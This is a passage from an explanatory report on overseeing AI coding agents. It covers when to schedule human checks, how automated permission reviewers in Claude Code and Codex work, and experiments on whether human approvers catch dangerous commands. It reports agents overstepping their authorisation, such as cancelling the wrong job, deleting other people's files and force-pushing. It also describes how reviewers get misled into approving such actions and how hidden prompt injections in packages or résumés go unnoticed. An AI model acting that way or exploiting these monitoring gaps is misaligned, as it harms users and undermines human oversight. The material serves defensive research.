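If the person checks only at the end, step 1 is wrong 15% of the time. They then inspect one step, wait for two and are back at the start. Step 2 contains the first mistake 12.75% of the time (0.85 × 0.15). They then inspect two steps, wait for one and continue from step 1:

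V(0) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), which gives V(0) = 2.39

The single check at the end is cheaper here, but at a success rate of 50% per step, checking both steps costs less, at 8.0 units compared with 8.5. The two schedules cost the same when each step succeeds about 62% of the time.

In longer tasks the best schedule often lies between these extremes. For five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and the same costs, the best schedule under the recurrence has checks after steps 2 and 5. It costs 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues use these numbers in an illustration, but say that someone who has confirmed step 2 should check again after step 3. By their own recurrence, that schedule costs 3.72 units from step 2 onwards, while waiting until step 5 costs 3.22.

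### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did all three kinds of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes so that only the timing of the checks differed.

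The calculated checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Participants spent longer confirming but less time diagnosing and waiting for repairs. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, while seven preferred one check at the end.

Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every timed comparison contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of the tasks would have had none, and the extra checks would only have slowed those down. No one in the experiment tried checking every step, so the results show only that intermediate checks beat the one alternative tested.

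The exact placement of checks may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of each schedule and found that their schedules were only slightly faster than the best policy that placed the same number of checks at random. This is encouraging for a team that can estimate its agent's overall error rate but not the rate for each step.

Participants' own sense of where to check was less reliable. Many thought shopping tasks were trivial and expected few checks, but agents often failed at them. The schedule was based on error rates, so it included more checks than participants expected.

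The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong and that the person notices when it's wrong. Neither assumption always held even in the preliminary study, where participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, which participants couldn't clearly call a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

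In this model, a check that misses an error does more harm than just wasting time. Once the person confirms a step, the model treats everything up to that point as correct, so later diagnosis starts in the wrong place. If the shop's developer confirms a faulty migration, they may spend the next hour looking for the fault in the account page.

### How far the calculation applies to software

Filling a cart is very different from changing a program over several weeks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request started from the code left after the previous one, and the agents never learned whether they had passed the hidden tests.

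On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains. In 39% of attempts, an agent got through the whole chain without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. A request that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. This effect is milder than Zhou and colleagues' assumption that everything after a mistake is wrong, but it is still a reason to find mistakes early. Later work repaired only 14–33% of the failed tests, depending on the agent.

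Finding a mistake didn't guarantee a repair either. When agents learned only that their work had failed and got one more attempt, they fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they were also told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. In Zhou and colleagues' recurrence, a corrected step succeeds as often as a first attempt, which is far more optimistic than these results. A reviewer who rejects a migration should therefore explain what is wrong with it.

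Sending the bare failure message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke. Hidden tests ran these checks without taking up anyone's time, so a team using human reviewers would have to weigh the reviewers' hours against a gain of this size.

### More reliable agents and irreversible losses

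The recurrence gives fewer checks as an agent improves. Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final check remained.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a simpler rule for long tasks in which an agent goes back to the last check whenever it finds an error. When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/p), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step. If a check takes as much work as four steps and one step in 100 fails, their exact formula gives a check about every 18 steps. If errors are 100 times rarer, at one step in 10,000, the gap grows only elevenfold, to about 198 steps.

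Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, about 5% of which the model got wrong. At each of three costs per check, the interval they predicted to be cheapest was the cheapest of those tested. However, a program that made no mistakes did the checking, and a person would find it hard to match that accuracy.

Many agents in use still stop often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

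Both calculations assume that redoing a bad step repairs the damage, but redoing a step can't restore customer data deleted without a backup. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such losses, and they suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

The two-step example can show why such checks might be worth keeping. Suppose now that step 1 writes the shop's migration and step 2 runs it on the customer table, so a faulty migration does permanent damage as well as losing time. A check between the steps prevents the damage if the reviewer always spots the fault. The table shows how much time that check adds compared with checking only at the end, and how much damage would justify it.

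| Success rate of each step | Extra time for the check | Faulty migrations run per task without it | Damage above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.67 units | 0.18 | 3.8 units |
| 99% | 0.98 units | 0.010 | 97 units |
| 99.9% | 1.00 unit | 0.001 | 997 units |

If one unit is a minute, the last threshold is about 17 hours of work. Corrupting every customer's record could easily create more work than that for the shop, so the check before the migration is still worthwhile even if the agent errs only once in 1,000 steps. For an edit that the developer can reverse in a few minutes, the intermediate check stops being worthwhile long before the agent is that reliable.

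The single-gate rule gives a similar answer in dollars. If a bad action would cost $1 million and the agent makes such a mistake once in 10,000 times, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes prevents $13.60 of expected loss per review, and each review costs $1.50. At one mistake in 100,000, the same reviewer saves only $1.36, less than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 89% would still save $8.90, so improving the check might be better than removing it.

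*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worthwhile. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, while AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. The argument is strongest for ordinary changes and weaker where a single remaining defect could cost millions, because the value of a review depends on the size of the loss as well as the number of defects.

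An estimate of average damage also leaves out the value of keeping a choice open while more information may arrive, which an irreversible action gives up. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises work on this value by the economists Arrow and Fisher, and later Dixit and Pindyck. Suppose the shop's migration would delete an old column that seems unused. If the shop keeps the column for another month, it may discover that the accounting system still reads it. In this case, the waiting time that normally counts against a gate would have some value.

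Checking only the irreversible actions may be cheap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each system. At that rate and $1.50 a review, checking the eight irreversible actions in every 1,000 would cost $12, compared with $1,500 for checking them all.

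The gate then has to detect those eight. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of reversibility for agents' actions, and by default its gate refers actions in the three least reversible classes to a person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging reversibility by an action's consequences, since restoring a file on the developer's machine doesn't withdraw a version that customers already have.

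It is also hard to show that an agent is reliable at rare, damaging steps. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, a team would need about 3,000 audited actions of the same kind with no failures to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The shop could collect that many test runs in a few weeks, but it may run only a few dozen migrations on live data in a year.

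## Handing routine approvals to rules and automated reviewers

Few of an agent's actions can do lasting damage, but an agent on manual settings also requests approval for many harmless ones. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, pauses for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A team can reduce the number of approval requests with a sandbox, standing rules, an automated reviewer or a combination of these.

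### What each method lets through

Letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). But inside the project folder, a sandboxed agent can still delete work the developer hasn't saved to version control, or write an account page that exposes phone numbers.

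Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. If the shop's tests start calling a payment company's test server, they will fail or trigger approval prompts until someone allows access to that address.

Standing rules work the same way however tired the developer is, but many of them match only a command's text. OpenAI's Codex lets users allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands outside the sandbox based on their opening words. A rule that allows the project's test command is narrow, while one that allows everything beginning with "python" is very broad, because Python can run any program, including one the agent has just written to empty a database table. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules and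 warns that broad ones often erase the boundary they were meant to make more convenient. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests rules about an action's consequences instead of its wording. Someone has to maintain both kinds, adding rules as the tools change and removing those that no current task needs.

An automated reviewer can take context into account, for instance by allowing a database reset that the developer requested and blocking one that the developer didn't. If it misjudges a harmful action as safe, the action goes ahead. It also needs a list of the systems that belong to the company. By default, Anthropic's reviewer trusts only the working folder and the online copies of its repository, so it may block routine work until an administrator adds the company's other repositories, storage and web domains.

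### How standing rules widen unnoticed

Tools often offer to create a standing rule while an approval prompt is holding up work. Suppose the shop's developer clicks "don't ask again" for Python commands so the agent can run a script that resizes product photos. Three weeks later, the agent uses Python to clean up after a failed migration. No prompt appears because the rule still applies, and the developer has forgotten about it.

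Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same permission. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of those who had written rules, which would mean about half did.

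A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with protections turned off.

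These figures don't show how often a broad rule led to damage, and some of these users may have been working in a disposable container, where a broad rule is reasonable. But the figures do mean that a team can't assume its approval gate still works just because nobody has removed it. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in most products grow during use and rarely shrink. Only two products supported any narrowing, and none showed users how far their permissions had grown during a session. A team can make up for this by reviewing its rules every month or so and deleting those it no longer needs.

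### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to turning the checks off. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. **Reading, searching and pre-approved commands** run without review. The pre-approved commands are those covered by a narrow standing rule.
2. **Edits to files in the project folder** also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
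3. **Everything else** goes to the automated reviewer. This includes most shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the starting of further agents.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the automated reviewer. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

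The review has up to two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. This slower review delays only the few actions flagged in the first stage.

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and the contents so that hostile text couldn't reach the reviewer. Adding this material back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the user's messages were also left out, the reviewer missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

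Because the reviewer's view is restricted, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

The reviewer is instructed to check whether the user authorised the particular action, even if it serves the user's goal. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block actions like this. Likewise, a request for a phone number field wouldn't authorise the agent to reset the shop's staging database, even if a reset would clear an error.

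When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than an interruption for the developer. After repeated blocks, auto mode pauses and the developer gets approval prompts again until approving the prompted action resumes it. Because nobody can answer prompts in an unattended run, Anthropic originally ended such runs after repeated blocks, but according to its newer documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

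### What the second judgment gains and loses

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before the March release: ordinary use by its employees, real cases in which an agent had overreached, and invented attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 real overreaching actions | Missed among 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
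| First judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both judgments | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second judgment covers only actions the first flagged, so it can't catch anything the first let through. It approves most of the actions flagged by mistake, but also some dangerous ones.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose these rates hold at the shop and one reviewed action in 1,000 is bad, as in the earlier dollar example. The second judgment then prevents about 780 false alarms for every extra bad action it lets through. If a bad action costs $10,000, the exchange saves money when a false alarm costs more than about $13. A false alarm that makes the agent try another command probably costs less than that, while one that leaves an overnight job unfinished could cost far more. If a bad action costs $1 million, the break-even point rises to nearly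 $1,300, and it would be better to have a careful person check that action.

The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

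Later tests gave different rates because they used different actions. The 89% catch rate in the shop's dollar examples came from the commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks meant to find the reviewer's weak points. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in everyday work, because Apollo chose the attacks for their difficulty.

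### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When it is on, a separate agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. Turning on Auto-review doesn't give Codex any new permissions.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's did in March. Besides the user's messages and the agent's commands, it gets the agent's visible progress reports and relevant output from earlier commands, so it could check a job number against an earlier search result. It does not get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

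When the reviewer denies a request, Codex must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes through review again, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

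The sandbox cut 10,000 possible prompts to 720, and the reviewer cut those to three. The numbers don't show whether the 713 approvals were right.

OpenAI's evidence about mistakes came largely from invented cases, because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It approved 99.1% of the requests that real users had approved. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and some users may have approved without reading.

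### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of overreaching actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates are hard to compare because OpenAI's researchers constructed their cases, while Anthropic used 52 real incidents. On data leaks that Anthropic invented, its reviewer missed 5.7%. Invented cases can be easier or harder than real ones, depending on who writes them.

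The false alarm rates have a similar problem. OpenAI's seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so the rate depends on which actions are counted. The two reviewers also handle different requests, since Auto-review gets only requests to act outside the sandbox. Each company tested its reviewer on its own employees' work, and both products have since switched to newer models.

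In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran the two products on the same 72 scenarios, ten times each. Each scenario put hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so most of the gap between the products came from the Claude models themselves, which rarely followed the hostile instructions. The data give a better measure of OpenAI's protections, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. OpenAI had already released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

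### When the request leaves out the limits

A miss rate also depends on who decides what counts as overreach. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague. One asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose, but deleting anyone else's files counted as overreach in the answer key.

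The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key marked as forbidden, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. These rates are much worse than the companies' own figures, but 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output, so no reviewer could have known them. The person who wrote the request might have known them, which gives a human approver an advantage over any model, provided they read the approval prompt.

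Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. They submitted the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
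| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's second judgment had reduced one by increasing the other. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. When requests were vague, more information about the files and jobs didn't reduce misses overall, but it did help once the limits were clear. When nine models were given the same test, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the output of earlier commands cut them to 2%.

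The stated limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%.

Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. This is consistent with OpenAI's policy of letting medium-risk actions go ahead in many cases, but a user's explicit limit may not hold when the reviewer predicts little harm.

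The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three passes over the same 24 forbidden actions with the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Yang and colleagues took their extra sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. A developer would leave gaps, but writing such a sentence takes very little effort. The shop's developer could add: "Change only the customer table and the account page, use only the throwaway test database, and don't delete or reset anything."

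The same approach works for permanent rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on invented agent actions that he had labelled against 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised every model's catch rate. One model's rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with an obvious interest in the result, but he released the data and the rules for others to check.

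### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an experimental feature that users had to choose. Anthropic announced it for the Team plan on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened it to all users on July 10. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans the following week.

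By November, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider, except at organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Those sessions still started in manual mode, as did unattended runs. That month, Anthropic also made automated review the default in a setup tool for new hosted agents. Another change that month affected some users who had turned off usage reporting. When Anthropic's server can't check an action for them, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action instead of using a built-in reviewer.

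In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who ran agents with no checks, but conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who read every prompt carefully. The change of default matters because it affects both groups. Anthropic justified it largely with the experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. That is a good argument for the average user but a weaker one for a team whose approvers do better than average.

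Auto mode may also move work to a later gate. Among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted it, auto mode users submitted about 25% more pull requests. They may have been busier developers to begin with, but someone still has to review those pull requests.

OpenAI chose a more cautious default. According to its documentation as of May 2026, the user still answered approval requests unless someone turned on Auto-review. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* that a Codex update on August 5 introduced safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

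All this happened so quickly that the research fell out of date. Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and published the results in May. Fifteen of the products asked people to approve actions while the agent was working. None used risk-based screening, in which software estimates each action's risk and asks a person only about the dangerous ones, though the survey noted that Codex came close by asking only when an action would leave the sandbox. The best research system stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests and lost only 2% of its usefulness. Four months after the survey's cut-off, a form of automated screening called auto mode was the default for many Claude Code users, although it usually blocks a risky action instead of asking about it.

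Wang and colleagues also argued that a better model can't replace people altogether, because only the user has some of the information it needs. Yang and colleagues' results directly support this part of their argument: switching to a stronger reviewer helped much less than telling the reviewer what the user had meant. The results also suggest that the user can supply this information once, in the request, instead of at every approval prompt.

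### What the companies still leave to people

Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. By default, the automated reviewer partly enforces this by blocking production releases and database migrations, and by preventing the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. But a user can lift many of these blocks by naming the specific action in the conversation, and the reviewer may allow an action by mistakenly classifying it as one the user named.

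In March, the actions blocked by default included pushing code directly to the main branch, the version the whole team shares. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, agents can now do this within the repository they are working in. An agent at the shop could therefore skip merge review unless the team has set the repository itself to refuse unreviewed changes.

Instructions given in conversation can also be lost during a long session. If the developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployment until the developer lifts the instruction. But Claude Code condenses earlier messages to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a standing rule for any limit that must hold.

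OpenAI gives similar warnings about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues found in tests by people and other models that it could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review considers only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop harm done inside. It also isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

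The shop should therefore write standing rules for the actions that its table lists as forbidden or as needing a person's approval. A rule that requires approval still triggers a prompt in auto mode. The automated reviewer can handle the remaining routine requests.

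## Testing whether approvers notice dangerous actions

A rule that requires a person's approval protects the shop only if the person notices when something is wrong, and an approval rate is a poor measure of that. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The users refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, but the dangerous one might not be among them, so they could be catching all, some or none of the dangerous requests.

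The 97% approval rate may mean that many people click without reading, as Anthropic believes, but careful people would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic's earlier figure, from March, was 93%. The rise could mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent had improved, or that different commands were triggering prompts.

The rates at other gates look very different. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months of 2025. The table compares the rates in the first and last tenth of their reviews with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code.

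| Gate | Approved | Rejected or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Action permission | 97% | 3% |
| Plan approval | 61% | 39% |
| Merge review, earliest reviews | 28% | 11% |
| Merge review, latest reviews | 42% | 6% |

The merge review figures don't add up to 100% because many reviewers leave comments without giving a decision. A user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about the feature, so a high rejection rate isn't evidence of a high catch rate. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which requests are bad before the approver sees them.

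### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment tested whether approvers notice dangerous actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

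The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two cells of the table follow from these totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
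| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If people and auto mode had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Adding a person's approval to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the shop's developer was as inattentive as these testers, confirming everything auto mode allows would bring back all the prompts and stop almost no additional commands.

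Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and don't show how the same person changes with fatigue. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

### How well the result applies to real work

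The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted database wouldn't have affected them. A developer whose company depends on that database might check more carefully. Research on visual search, where people look for a target among similar items, offers some support for this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. However, how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward did.

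Other facts suggest the experiment may have been fair to people. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, fewer than half of working developers believed they read permission requests carefully.

Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. A vendor recorded the answers, but auto mode's score still depends on which commands the study used. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate from the experiment, so auto mode could have scored well by blocking too many harmless commands. Its false alarm rate of 0.4% in the March test makes that unlikely, though that test used different actions.

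Because each tester received only one planted command, the experiment gives a good estimate of the average but doesn't show how testers differ. An average of one in seven could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. If some people read everything, a team could give them the serious approvals. If everyone reads only occasionally, choosing different approvers won't help, and the team has to change the prompts or show fewer of them.

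Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, responded on his weblog the day after Anthropic published the results. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In his example, a software package includes an instruction to fetch some files before running the tests, and the fetching command steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A person reading the approval prompt would have the same difficulty as the automated reviewer.

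A study from outside Anthropic also found that people rarely notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with secretly compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and technical experts were more susceptible than others in some scenarios. Participants were judging an agent's work as a whole instead of answering permission prompts, so the result doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure. But the experts' susceptibility makes it harder to attribute the testers' poor result entirely to a lack of expertise.

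### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

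Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity Anthropic tested.

The rates of serious harm, 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the pipeline flags each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 100 of the manual ones and 263 of the auto mode ones. Both modes would then have had about six seriously harmful sessions. If the pipeline flagged both modes equally often, auto mode had less than half as much serious harm.

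Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. Some may have had broad standing rules that could have let a harmful command run without a prompt. The comparison therefore supports the experiment's conclusion, but it can't show how much of the difference came from people failing to notice harmful commands in the prompts they approved.

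### An experiment in which people refused more

People scored much better in Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, including buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

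Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreaches. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

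| Design | Overreaches blocked | Prompts per person | Average time, including rule-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides when to ask | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes the rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve or block every action blocked dangerous ones at least as often as people who had a model's help, though the six-point gap could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The difference for user-written rules was more reliable. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people reviewed every action.

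The rules failed mainly because they left most of the decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 overreaches came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Another 15 overreaches ran under "allow" rules. Every private-data action that day was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate private-data actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also received 56 prompts for actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

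People stopped about 60% of bad actions when Yan asked them to approve or reject each action, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Severity can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous and Yan's overreaches were mostly mild. In Yan's group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises to 68%, which shows how much the result depends on which actions are tested.

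The working conditions are a more likely explanation. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding and saw commands. Yan's session also ended after 18 actions, long before the 50 prompts at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

Bad requests were far more common in Yan's experiment too, at seven in 18. But people didn't refuse more when the model filtered out harmless actions and the share rose to seven in ten. They approved 46.1% of the overreaches, even though Yan had told them the assistant would ask only when it was unsure.

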